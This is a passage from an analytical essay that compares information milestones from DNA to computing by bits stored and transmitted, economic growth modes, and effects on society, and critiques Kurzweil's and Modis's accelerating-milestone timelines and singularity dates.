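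Counting every copy of the same information can greatly inflate a total. The fastest-growing bacteria that Gillings and colleagues mention double about every ten minutes and have a genome of five million base pairs, or 1.25 megabytes. With unlimited food, one such cell would have about 2 × 10¹⁶ descendants after nine hours, weighing perhaps 20 kilograms. Their DNA would come to more bytes than all the world's storage devices could hold in 2021, but apart from a few mutations, it would all be copies of the same 1.25 megabytes.

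A rough count of distinct DNA might include one genome for each of ten million species, at a billion bases each, though both numbers are only illustrative. The total is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ bytes, which would fit on 84 of those hard drives. Hilbert estimates that the world's storage technologies could hold 2.6 × 10¹⁸ bytes in 1986. Less than 1% of this was digital, but if the share was anywhere near 1%, digital storage was already several times larger than the DNA total. If so, digital storage had overtaken DNA by 1986 when copies are excluded, but will not do so until around 2220 when they are counted.

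The digital totals include copies too. Hilbert and López allowed for repetition within a file but not for the same video stored on a million hard drives. They imagine putting all the world's files on one disk and keeping only what is unique, which nobody can do in practice. The copies hardly affect the comparison with ten million genomes, because digital storage would fall behind only if fewer than one byte in three million were original.

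The way copies are counted also explains why two claims seem to contradict each other. Hilbert and López calculated that the DNA in one human adult could store more than all the world's devices in 2007, whereas Gillings and colleagues found that digital storage in 2014 was 500 times larger than the genomes of everyone alive. The first figure counts a genome for every cell that has one, while the second counts only one genome per person.

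### Measuring flow instead of storage

Another approach is to ask how much information is moving. Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, estimated how many bits per second living things send to one another. They counted only bacteria and other simple cells, which outnumber all other cells by roughly a thousand to one, and multiplied four numbers:

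- 7 × 10²⁹ cells that live in biofilms, the slimy layers that microbes form on surfaces;
- 6 neighbours with which each cell can communicate;
- 0.004 as the share of cells communicating at any moment, on the assumption that 40% are active and that those spend 1% of their time signalling;
- 10⁻⁴ bits per second between each pair.

The result is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ bits per second. The same method gives only 3 × 10¹¹ bits per second for human conversation, assuming eight billion people each spend a tenth of their time exchanging 39 bits per second with each of ten others. For technology, Lingam and colleagues used internet traffic, which they estimated at 3.8 × 10¹⁴ bits per second in 2017. Assuming growth of 26% a year, traffic was still about a billion times lower than the microbial rate in 2022 and would overtake it around 2113.

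This date is close to the first forecast for storage, which Lingam and colleagues find intriguing. The match is probably a coincidence, since the gap in flow is about a million times smaller than the gap in storage and the assumed growth is slower. The date also depends on poorly known numbers. The figure of 10⁻⁴ bits per second fits experiments with *E. coli* engineered to send messages, but other experiments with the same species reached 10⁻². Using the higher figure moves the crossing to about 2133. If internet traffic grew by 15% a year instead of 26%, the crossing would come around 2176.

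The flow estimate covers only simple cells and internet traffic, so it leaves out nerve impulses and everything that moves inside a single computer. An estimate of processing should include both, but the available estimates are even less certain. Landenmark and colleagues suggested that cells could together read up to about 10³⁹ bases of DNA per second, a quadrillion times the estimate for microbial signalling. They multiplied all the DNA on Earth by 30 bases per second, the speed at which one enzyme reads it. That would require an enzyme at every base, but a bacterium has only a few thousand of these enzymes for a genome of several million bases.

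Comparisons between brains and computers also depend on how many of each are counted. Gillings and colleagues estimate that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ synaptic operations per second, and that all the world's general-purpose computers in 2007 performed more than 10¹⁸ instructions per second. They conclude that information technology has vastly exceeded any single human. But if one synaptic operation is worth one instruction, by the same figures all those computers together matched between 64 and 6,400 people.

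### Five criteria, five rankings

Quantity is only one way to compare the milestones. The table below ranks them on five criteria as they stand today, rather than when they first appeared. A rank of 1 is the highest.

| Milestone | Quantity | Fidelity | Speed | Range of messages | New processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA replication | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Nervous systems | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
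| Writing | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3= | 4 |
| Printing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3= | 5 |
| Computing | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

DNA ranks first by quantity of information, by a huge margin, when every copy is counted. Gillings and colleagues cite an estimate that a human brain can store 10¹² bytes. At that capacity, eight billion people would hold about as much as all the world's devices did in 2021, and including other animals' brains probably puts nervous systems ahead of computers. Nervous systems rank last for copying fidelity because nothing copies the contents of a brain directly.

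Speed here means how soon a message arrives or a copy is ready. Nerve signals take milliseconds, a hand press could print a sheet in under a minute, the fastest bacteria take about ten minutes to double, and a scribe took around an hour to copy a page.

The last two columns rest on judgement. The number of possible messages is practically infinite for all five, so the range column reflects the kinds of things each carrier can hold. A computer can store texts, sounds, pictures and genomes, while DNA holds instructions for cells. Brains hold skills that nobody has written down. Nervous systems rank first for new processing because they let animals learn quickly within a lifetime, but computers could reasonably rank first instead because they can follow any procedure. Printing ranks last because readers still had to do the processing.

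Computing ranks above writing and printing in every column, but the order of every other pair of milestones reverses in at least one column. Averaging the ranks would put computing first overall, but the average depends on the choice of columns. Adding a column for durability would favour writing, since scholars can still read 5,000-year-old clay tablets from Uruk, while few hard drives last twenty years. Living things would rank first for energy efficiency, because cells compute about a million times more efficiently than electronic devices, according to a figure that Lingam and colleagues cite.

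The order within a column can also change with the definition. The fast-growing bacterium copies its genome at about 17,000 bits per second, while people speak at about 39. Ranking by bits per second would put DNA ahead of nervous systems in the speed column, at least if speech is used to measure what brains can pass on. Counting only distinct sequences would move DNA from first place for quantity to near the bottom.

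### More bits, more use?

None of these counts measures what the information is good for. Animals hold less than 1% of the world's DNA, so a ranking by bits would give their evolution very little weight. The largest plant genome that Gillings and colleagues mention has about 40 times as many bases as a human one, but nobody concludes that the plant is 40 times as complex.

The digital counts have the same weakness. Hilbert and López calculate that a minute of television carries as much information as roughly 12 million words, because describing every visible change on the screen would take about that many. The 100-million-word encyclopedia in the first table therefore equals about eight minutes of television. Hilbert and López warn that their figures don't measure value, but argue that researchers need to count bits before they can work out the value of each bit.

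That order of work makes sense for studying a single technology over time. Between milestones, though, the value per bit could vary far more than the number of bits does. By Hilbert's estimate, paper and all other analogue media held less than 0.5% of the world's stored information in 2014. That share included everything people had written or printed on paper, from laws and scriptures to scientific journals.

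## Did changes in information processing raise growth and the scale of societies?

The main alternative to counting bits is to rank milestones by their effects. Economic growth is the usual measure, because estimates of world output go back much further than records of wages or health. If changes in information processing have driven human history, growth should have sped up after the biggest of those changes.

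### Three growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) tries to describe two million years of economic output with a few simple curves. The May 2000 revision uses 54 estimates of output, each expressed as the number of people that output could support at subsistence level. Most come from DeLong (1998). For dates before 10,000 BCE, Hanson substituted two population estimates based largely on genetic evidence: 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million in about 750,000 BCE.

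Hanson looked for growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy but grows so much faster that it eventually dominates. If the old mode alone would produce *x* and the new one *y*, total output is

(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

When *a* = 1, the old and new modes add up. A value above 1 means that the new mode competes with the old one and replaces it fairly suddenly, as when farmers took land from hunters. A value below 1 means that each mode helps the other, so the change is gradual. The best fit has *a* = 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry.

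| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | About 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | More than 9.2 |

The first row tracks the largest animal brains, which Hanson included for comparison although they are not economic output. Each mode in the table is about 140 to 250 times faster than the one before. If the next mode were faster by a similar factor, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson expected such a mode within a century if faster modes are possible at all. In the abstract of another version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

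The two-week figure depends heavily on the formula. A plain sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for Hanson's preferred formula. The sum gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, and puts the next doubling time anywhere from less than three weeks to four years. It also predicted the century after 1900 better when Hanson fitted both models to the data up to that year. The sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold and his preferred formula predicted 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold.

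Nobody has observed the 6.3-year doubling time either. It would require growth of about 12% a year, and the world economy has never come close to that. Hanson attributed the gap to the transition to industry still being under way in 2000, but growth has not moved towards 12% since then.

### How good are the early figures?

For most of history, DeLong had population estimates but no figures for output. He inferred output per person from population growth, since in poor societies more food mostly led to more people. For the period since 1800, he also multiplied output per person by another factor of four to allow for new kinds of goods, a step he described as somewhat arbitrary. A factor of four is two doublings, about a fifth of the doublings Hanson credits to industry.

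There is even less evidence for the hunting mode. A population that grows from 10,000 to 500,000 in 1.25 million years doubles about every 220,000 years, which is almost exactly the fitted figure. The curve therefore adds very little to those two population figures, which are rough guesses. If language or better tools had sped up growth for 50,000 years in between, we could not tell from the data.

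History may not have distinct modes at all. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same record could reflect continuous acceleration. Roodman (2020) built a statistical model of that kind, in which random shocks push growth above or below an accelerating path. The model fits most of the period since 10,000 BCE well, but fits the surge of the 19th century and the steady growth of recent decades less well. Still, it would produce a deviation as large as the 19th-century surge about one time in ten.

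### Where the information milestones fall

Farming was a new way to get food, and industry added coal, steam power and factories, but neither began with a new information carrier. Writing appeared about 1,650 years after the date Hanson gives for farming becoming dominant, and the farming mode then continued for thousands of years. In the four-part version of the model, growth first speeds up in 1730, almost three centuries after printing appeared, and industry takes over four decades before computing. In Hanson's preferred version, the change to industry is so gradual that printing and computing both fall within it, but neither starts a new mode.

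Printing may well have needed centuries to change the economy, so a defender of the information view could say that the effects were delayed. But if the delay can be any length, almost any earlier invention could explain an acceleration, including the mechanical clock and the ocean-going ship. The delays would also have to range from about 290 years for printing to 4,900 for writing if both led to industry. If electronic computers had the same delay as printing, a new mode would begin in the 2230s.

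The claim that information milestones were necessary but not sufficient is easier to defend. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, call farming an energy transition, but argue that advances in energy and information reinforce each other. Surplus food supports people who spend their time learning and keeping records, and what they learn helps others find new sources of energy. This would explain why the two kinds of advance are hard to separate. But it doesn't help predict the next acceleration, because industry also needed coal and much else, and China and Korea printed books for centuries without industrial growth.

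Hanson's own suggestions about causes give information a larger role. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. Hanson thought the journals might be an early sign of the industrial mode, in which networks of specialists spread knowledge that had previously travelled with seeds and tools. The evidence is weak, as he acknowledged, because other measures grew at similar rates. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so an economy that doubled about every 15 years would roughly match one of these measures whatever caused its growth.

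He also suggested that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density. *Growth Mode Jump Example* illustrates this with a model of early human culture. A small isolated group loses skills as people copy them badly. Once groups are close enough together to copy one another's improvements, they can gain skills faster than they lose them. In that model, a denser population speeds up growth by improving the flow of information.

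### Do societies need better records before they can grow?

World totals cannot show whether a particular society grew because it kept better records, but there is a plausible reason why it might. A group of ten people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a group of a hundred contains 4,950. *Transitions in the organization of human societies* describes how a group splits when its members no longer have time to keep one another informed and the differences in what they know lead to conflict. Officials, written records and money let people cooperate without all those conversations.

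Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for this limit in Seshat, a database of past societies. They used 414 records of 285 polities, which are independent political units ranging from villages to empires. The records cover 30 regions, beginning in the Neolithic and stopping before each region industrialised. For each century, Seshat's researchers and the experts they consult record features such as the capital's size and whether people used coins.

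An earlier study had combined 51 of these features into nine measures. Four concern scale: population, territory, the capital's population and the number of levels in the hierarchy. The others are government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money. Shin and colleagues then relied on principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of measures that account for most of the variation:

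- Overall complexity, in which all nine measures rise together, accounts for 77% of the variation.
- A balance score accounts for another 6%. It rises with writing, texts and money, and falls with population and territory, so a society that is large for its level of record-keeping has a low score.

Shin and colleagues calculated the average balance score at each level of complexity and found that it changed direction twice. At low complexity the score falls, because societies are mainly getting bigger. At a complexity of about −2.5 (zero is roughly the sample average), which they call the Scale Threshold, it starts to rise as writing, texts and money catch up. At about −0.5, the Information Threshold, it starts to fall again as growth in scale takes over. Upper Egypt was near the Scale Threshold around 3600 BCE and near the Information Threshold around 2100 BCE.

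Their example of what happens at the upper threshold is the Kansai region of Japan, whose complexity rose from −0.57 in 400 CE to 1.64 in 600 CE. By then it had a national treasury and was adopting Chinese script and a formal law code. Its dominant clan had also greatly expanded its territory over those two centuries.

If this reading is right, societies grow until they need better records, which then let them grow further, so information processing was partly a result of scale. This fits the early history of writing in Mesopotamia, where growing cities needed accounts. Shin and colleagues suggest that few societies in the Americas developed writing because few became large enough to need it, perhaps because they lacked animals that could carry riders and heavy loads.

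But the Inca show that the thresholds are not strict requirements. By 1500 the Cuzco region had only knotted cords for records, yet its complexity was 0.02, above the Information Threshold. Its balance score was very low, at −2.26. The sample contains only six regions in the Americas and leaves out the Maya, who had writing, and the Aztecs.

The 414 records also contain less information than 414 independent observations would, because many describe the same region at intervals of about a century. The researchers used statistical estimates to fill gaps and handle expert disagreement, and found the thresholds mainly by inspecting graphs. Some of the pattern could come from how societies were coded. Shin and colleagues warn that advanced societies may look alike because they have reached the top of scales designed for pre-modern states. The balance score could then fall at high complexity simply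 because population can keep rising after the writing score has reached its maximum.

Apparent clusters in the data need similar caution. *The two types of society* largely confirms earlier findings that societies fall into two broad types. But Shin and colleagues found that one of the two clusters in their data probably reflects how developed each region was when its records began.

War could also explain why scale and record-keeping rise together. A ruler who conquers a neighbour gains territory and needs tax records to pay the army. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of this kind of research, describes work by Peter Turchin and others that treats warfare as the driver of large states. The thresholds show an order in which changes tended to happen, but not that better records caused the growth.

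### Why computers took so long to raise productivity

Modern statistics are much better, but the effects of a new technology can still be hard to find in them. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had been buying computers for more than thirty years, yet productivity growth had slowed.

The economic historian David (1990), in *The dynamo and the computer*, compared the delay with the slow spread of electric motors in factories. A factory went through roughly three stages:

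1. A steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from it to the machines. The machines that needed most power had to stand near the shaft.
2. An electric motor replaced the engine, but the owner kept the shafts, belts and layout, so the savings were modest.
3. Each machine got its own motor. Managers could now arrange the machines in the order in which workers used them.

Most of the gain came in the third stage, which required new machine tools, new buildings and managers who knew how to use them. Power companies were selling electricity in the early 1880s. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, describe a US productivity slowdown that lasted more than 25 years. They attribute the sharp acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to the new kind of factory.

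Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, review evidence that computers needed similar changes. Hospitals that adopted electronic medical records cut their costs only after several years, and mainly if they could hire people with the right skills nearby. Hospitals that couldn't hire such people still had higher costs six years later.

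Some of the delay comes from how productivity is measured. Suppose a company moves ten of its hundred workers from production to redesigning how the company works. Output falls by a tenth, and so does measured productivity, although the ten workers are building something valuable. If the redesign succeeds, productivity later rises above its old level. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

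As with writing, slow early gains are a poor guide to the eventual effect. Other useful technologies need little reorganisation. Shops and hospitals, for example, adopted lasers without having to be rebuilt.

The gains from computers were large by ordinary standards once they arrived. The think tank ITIF (2018) credits information technology with more than half of American productivity growth since the late 20th century. It cites a study in which electricity and the internal combustion engine together account for 30% between 1899 and 1941, which is probably an underestimate. But these are shares of growth, so computers could contribute this much without starting a new growth mode. If a technology supplies half of a 2% growth rate while older technologies contribute less than before, the economy still grows at 2%.

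### General-purpose technologies

Economists who compare computers with electricity usually class both as general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who introduced the idea in the 1990s, emphasised the feedback between makers and users. For example, better chips let engineers design new products, and sales of those products pay for better chips.

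This feedback is supposed to make the effect on growth last. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only until most people had one. An invention that raises output by 20% over twenty years adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterwards, although output stays higher. General-purpose technologies can keep adding to growth because people keep finding new uses for them. Inventions that help people invent, such as the microscope, can also keep adding to growth, and writing and printing are arguably inventions of this kind.

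Most general-purpose technologies are not mainly for handling information. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey include the printing press and the computer, but also bronze, railways and the three-masted sailing ship. Their 2005 book *Economic Transformations* lists 24 general-purpose technologies since farming began, and only four are mainly for handling information: writing, printing, the computer and the internet.

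The economic historian Alexander Field objects that economists are too loose about which technologies they call general-purpose. The number of uses a technology has does not determine its importance, since the cotton gin had enormous consequences with only one use and the felt-tipped pen hardly matters despite having many. Field also doubts that steam, electricity and computers have enough in common for one category to be useful.

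Bekar and colleagues reply by listing six characteristics of a general-purpose technology, one of which is that it has no close substitute. That excludes the felt-tipped pen, because people can write with something else, but not electricity, because most modern machines would stop without it. They admit the boundary is a matter of degree, and compare it to the line between an industry with a few large firms and one with many.

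This answers the example of the pen, but it is still hard to show that a technology is not general-purpose. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents to test whether electricity qualifies, and found that electrical patents had a narrower influence than chemical ones. Bekar and colleagues object that a patent for a radio doesn't need to cite the discovery of electricity. They are right about patents, but they also hold that failing to find the six characteristics in a technology never proves that it lacks them. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) think the label "general-purpose technology" fits AI badly, because economists designed it for individual technologies and AI is a growing system of many.

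The six characteristics listed by Bekar and colleagues have one clear advantage over some other definitions, because they don't require a general-purpose technology to have large effects. Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, by contrast, require "a protracted aggregate impact". Lasers meet Bekar and colleagues' conditions, but didn't have effects that large.

### How large was the effect of each milestone?

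In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone propose a scale for comparing effects. To count at all, a change has to be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it. They then ask how broad it is, that is, how many parts of life it affects, and how extreme, which depends on the size of the change for its time. This gives three levels:

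- Narrowly transformative: an irreversible change mainly in one area. Nuclear weapons did this to war.
- Transformative: an irreversible change in most important parts of life, as with electricity.
- Radically transformative: a change that is also extreme enough to alter measures of human progress and well-being sharply, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI corresponds to the highest of these levels. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place computers and the internet one level down, alongside electricity. They do not rate writing or printing, but the historical evidence suggests the ratings in this table.

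| Milestone | Irreversible? | Breadth | Extremity | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Not everywhere | Broad, after centuries | No visible rise in world growth | Transformative |
| Printing | Yes | Broad in Europe | Faster growth in some cities | Transformative |
| Computing | Yes | Very broad | Much of recent growth, but no new growth mode | Transformative |

The Greeks lost writing around 1200 BCE, when the palaces that had used it for accounts collapsed, and did without it for about 400 years. The best evidence that printing led to faster growth is Dittmar's study of European cities, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. Language might belong at the highest level of the scale, but nobody has the data to check. DNA and nervous systems changed life far more than writing, printing or language did, but they can't be compared on this scale because it only covers human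 societies.

Writing, printing and computing therefore each had very large effects if "very large" means something like the effects of electricity, but none of them alone had effects on the scale of farming or industry. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no agreed case in which a single technology caused a change of that size by itself, although domesticated plants and steam power may have started such a change. They add that AI could be different because one underlying method produces a whole cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robots that learn.

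Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, also compares AI with farming and industry, but for a different reason. He argues that general-purpose technologies usually change societies gradually, but that if AI replaces human labour in most kinds of work, the agricultural and industrial revolutions become the closest precedents. This condition, like part of Karnofsky's definition, concerns who does the work.

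## Do milestones really come faster towards the present?

Another way to forecast from milestones is to look only at the time between them, not the size of their effects. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who divides history into six epochs running from atoms to an intelligent universe, argues that these gaps have been shrinking for billions of years. In The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls this the law of accelerating returns and treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He expects the acceleration to lead, in about 2045, to what he calls the Singularity, a sudden transformation of human abilities by machines far more intelligent than people.

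### Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil's best-known evidence is the chart *Countdown to Singularity*, in which each point is an event. According to the chart's data page, the horizontal axis gives the number of years since the event, and the vertical axis gives the number of years until the next one. In the main version both axes are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with gaps of about a billion years between the oldest events and a few decades between the most recent.

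Kurzweil took the events from several lists, some of them very uneven. The American Museum of Natural History's list goes straight from the pyramids to Columbus, a gap of 4,092 years, and so leaves out printing.

Another version of the chart uses a single list by the physicist Theodore Modis. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis describes how he made it:

1. He collected 302 entries from 15 timelines, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar".
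2. He sorted them by age into intervals that get longer towards the past.
3. Where entries clustered, he treated the cluster as one "canonical" milestone and gave it roughly the average date.

This produced 28 milestones, beginning with the Big Bang. The eight most recent, dated in years before 2000, are the wheel and writing (4,907), Greek democracy and the Buddha (2,437), the number zero and the fall of Rome (1,440), the Renaissance and printing (539), the steam engine (223), modern physics and electricity (100), DNA and the transistor (50), and the Internet and the human genome (5).

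Modis acknowledges the weaknesses of his data. Only 12 of the 15 timelines were independent. One of the others consisted of his own guesses, and another had no dates, so he added them himself. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

Kurzweil's chart doesn't by itself predict anything about the future. Soon after the book came out, the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the present and extended the line to the previous month. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he reported that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past, and that extending a line on two logarithmic scales isn't valid. He is right, since a logarithmic scale of "years ago" never reaches the present, let alone the future. His forecast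 therefore has to rest on his other evidence, such as trends in computing power.

### A curve with an end date

Other researchers have tried to get a date from these lists by turning each gap into a rate. A gap of 50 years, for example, becomes a rate of one-fiftieth of a milestone per year. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov used this method on a list of his own, and Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, applied it to Modis's. If *t* is the calendar year, the rate closely follows

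rate = 2.054/(2029 − *t*)

This curve is a hyperbola. As *t* approaches 2029, the denominator approaches zero and the rate grows without limit. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. An exponential curve has no singularity, because it gets steeper forever but never becomes infinite. Korotayev is surprised that Kurzweil explained mathematical singularities in his book but kept calling his own chart exponential.

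Under the formula, each gap between milestones is about half the time remaining until 2029. Milestones came about once every thousand years when that date was 2,000 years away, and about once a century when it was 200 years away.

Korotayev had doubted the exercise because he disagreed with many of the choices and dates on both lists. He changed his mind when Panov's list gave almost the same curve as Modis's, with an end date of 2027. Panov and Modis had worked independently and shared no sources. Only one event, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Yet each curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in its list, and Korotayev concludes that they describe a real regularity in evolution over the past four billion years.

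Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion in 2027 or 2029, because of what happened to world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to population figures and calculated that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They meant that growth could not continue in the same way. The curve had fitted centuries of data very well, but it failed as its end date approached, with population starting to fall below it in the early 1970s. Korotayev thinks the end dates for milestones also point to a slowdown, which he believes has already begun.

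### How a list-maker can produce the same line

The straight line could also come from how people make lists. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, describes someone who wants to cover a very long period but also include recent events. On an ordinary timeline, the recent events would be crammed together at one end. The obvious solution is to spread events evenly along a logarithmic timeline, on which 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago are equally spaced.

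Even spacing on such a timeline means that each event is a fixed number of times older than the next one. Call this number *r*. If the nearer event happened *T* years ago, the older one happened *rT* years ago, and the gap between them is

*rT* − *T* = (*r* − 1)*T*

So every gap is proportional to the age of the event. Taking logarithms gives

log(gap) = log(*r* − 1) + log *T*

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Kurzweil plots each gap against the older event instead of the nearer one, but this only shifts the line.

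The table shows the result when *r* = 3. Each gap is twice the age of the nearer event.

| Years before the list was made | Gap to the next event | If made in 2000 | If made in 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 810 | 540 | 1190 | 790 |
| 270 | 180 | 1730 | 1330 |
| 90 | 60 | 1910 | 1510 |
| 30 | 20 | 1970 | 1570 |
| 10 | – | 1990 | 1590 |

Someone who made such a list in 1600 would therefore get the same line as someone in 2000, except that it would end in 1600. Both lines could appear even if history had not sped up.

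Korotayev's hyperbola has the same form. If each event is twice as old as the next, the rate is 2/(*t*\* − *t*), where *t*\* is the year the list was made. His formula has 2.054 instead of 2, and its *t*\* is 2029 instead of a year around 2000. This end date is somewhat later than the list because the last gaps on the list are longer than they would be if the events were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

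The close fit is also less impressive than it sounds. The gaps on Modis's list range from 45 years to about six billion, so even large errors hardly show on a logarithmic scale. If every gap were wrong by a factor of two, the curve would still account for about 98% of the variation. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* reports that a straight line through the same data on ordinary scales accounts for only 70%.

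Modis has changed some of his dates substantially. His older list dates the origin of spoken language to 2.2 million years ago, and a newer one dates it to about 267,000 years ago. The older list also places the appearance of *Homo sapiens* 230,000 years before the domestication of fire, while the newer one places fire more than 400,000 years before *Homo sapiens*. Both lists fit a smooth curve very well, so the fit is weak evidence that the dates are right.

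The match between Modis and Panov doesn't rule out this explanation either. Both drew up their lists in the early 2000s, and two people who space events in the same way when looking back from the same date should get similar curves even from different sources.

### Do people remember history on a logarithmic scale?

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a deeper cause in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006). He first presented a list of his own, in which the main chapters of history fall at intervals that halve each time and run out in about 2040. He measured them in lifetimes of 80 years:

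- 512 lifetimes before 2040, modern humans began to spread from Africa.
- 64 lifetimes before, people in Sumer and Egypt had writing.
- 8 lifetimes before, Europe had the Renaissance and printing.
- 1 lifetime before, the first commercial computers were in use.

Then he warned readers not to take the list too seriously. He was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see 2040, so he might have picked events that suited him. A historian in 1525 could have done the same. Printing reached Europe in about 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the dates would converge on 1540.

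Schmidhuber proposed that people and societies give equal amounts of memory to stretches of the past that get longer the further back they go. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much memory as events from four to eight lifetimes ago, although the second period is twice as long. Only a few memories survive from each period, so important events always seem to come faster towards the present. He thought this might be why there have always been prophets who say the end is near.

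He offered this as a possibility and did not test it, but it would explain why list-makers produce logarithmic timelines without intending to. The blog post gives a plausible example of how older events get combined. A modern list-maker might sum up the 16th century as "the Reformation", but give the 20th century separate entries for radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons and the Internet.

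### Modis's replies

Modis raised the same objection to his own argument in 2012. A woman had told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people in a thousand years would have heard of either. He admitted that fading memories alone could explain the pattern.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, gives three replies. First, people are unlikely to have forgotten the greatest events of the past 700,000 years. Second, his forecasts depend mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything that important. Third, people recognised many milestones immediately, such as the Internet, or even in advance, such as nuclear energy.

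The first two replies answer the concern about simple forgetting, since nobody is likely to leave out fire or writing. But events can also disappear from a list when they are merged into one milestone. One milestone on Modis's new list combines the Buddha, Greek democracy, Euclid, the Roman Empire and the first Chinese empire, which are spread over several centuries. Nuclear energy and the Internet, less than 50 years apart, are separate milestones. His sorting method encourages this because its intervals get longer towards the past. Modis says that clusters in the data suggested the intervals for the older list, but those clusters come from timelines that may have the same bias.

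The objection is that people overrate some events of their own time, as Modis suspected in the case of Facebook. The third reply shows only that they don't often overlook great ones, so it doesn't answer the objection.

### Does the end date move?

In principle, comparing lists of milestones made in different years could distinguish a real acceleration from one created by how people make lists. A real acceleration should have a fixed end date, so lists from 1700, 1900 and 2000 should all give roughly the same year. If the acceleration comes from how people make lists, the end date should move forward with the year of the list.

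Korotayev reports several earlier attempts to calculate such a date. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) recalculates the date for the lists by Modis and Panov.

| Who calculated it | Events used | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Human history | 1921 or 2025 |
| Sergey Grinchenko, 2001 | Evolution and human history | 1981 |
| Panov, 2005 | Panov's list | 2004 |
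| Schmidhuber, 2006 | His own list | About 2040 |
| Korotayev | Modis's list | 2029 |
| Korotayev | Panov's list | 2027 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Modis's list | About 2058 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Panov's list | About 2016 |

The 2058 date is partly due to a mistake. Bellina and colleagues counted Modis's dates back from 2020, although he had counted from 2000, so they put the Internet in 2015. Correcting this would move the end date to about 2038, give or take about 18 years. Even so, three methods of calculation have given three different end dates for Panov's list.

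Most of these dates are within a few decades of when they were proposed, as the objection predicts. The exception is Adams's second date, which was 116 years after he wrote in 1909. But almost all the lists come from one generation, so they are a poor test of the objection. Removing recent events from a modern list doesn't help, because someone looking back from the present also chose the older ones. A fair test would need many lists from different centuries.

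A moving end date would not prove that list-makers are biased. Bellina and colleagues repeat von Foerster's point that the end date for world population also depends on where the data stop. Charlemagne, using figures up to the year 800, would have put it 300 years ahead, while Napoleon would have put it about 30 years ahead. Nobody chose those population figures because they seemed important. The date moved because small changes in the data, or in the real growth rate, can shift the end of a hyperbola by centuries.

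The strongest evidence that innovation has sped up comes from records that people made at the time. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of US patents has grown roughly exponentially since about 1860. Most patents are for minor inventions, so the count is weak evidence about great milestones, but it shows growth without an end date. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* suggests that population growth explains some of the acceleration. If every billion people produce a steady number of breakthroughs per century, a larger population will produce them faster.

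Milestones may therefore really have become more frequent, but we can't tell from these lists by how much, even if every event on them deserves its place. Whether every event does is a separate question, which concerns choosing examples because they are known to have succeeded.

### AI as the fourteenth milestone

In his 2025 paper, Modis adds AI to the list and forecasts the milestone after it. He now covers only human history, and works as follows:

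1. He collects 128 entries. ChatGPT supplied 25 of them, which he checked and edited. Others come from Sagan, from the biochemist Paul Boyer, from Modis himself with a colleague, and from four scientists who had already seen his list.
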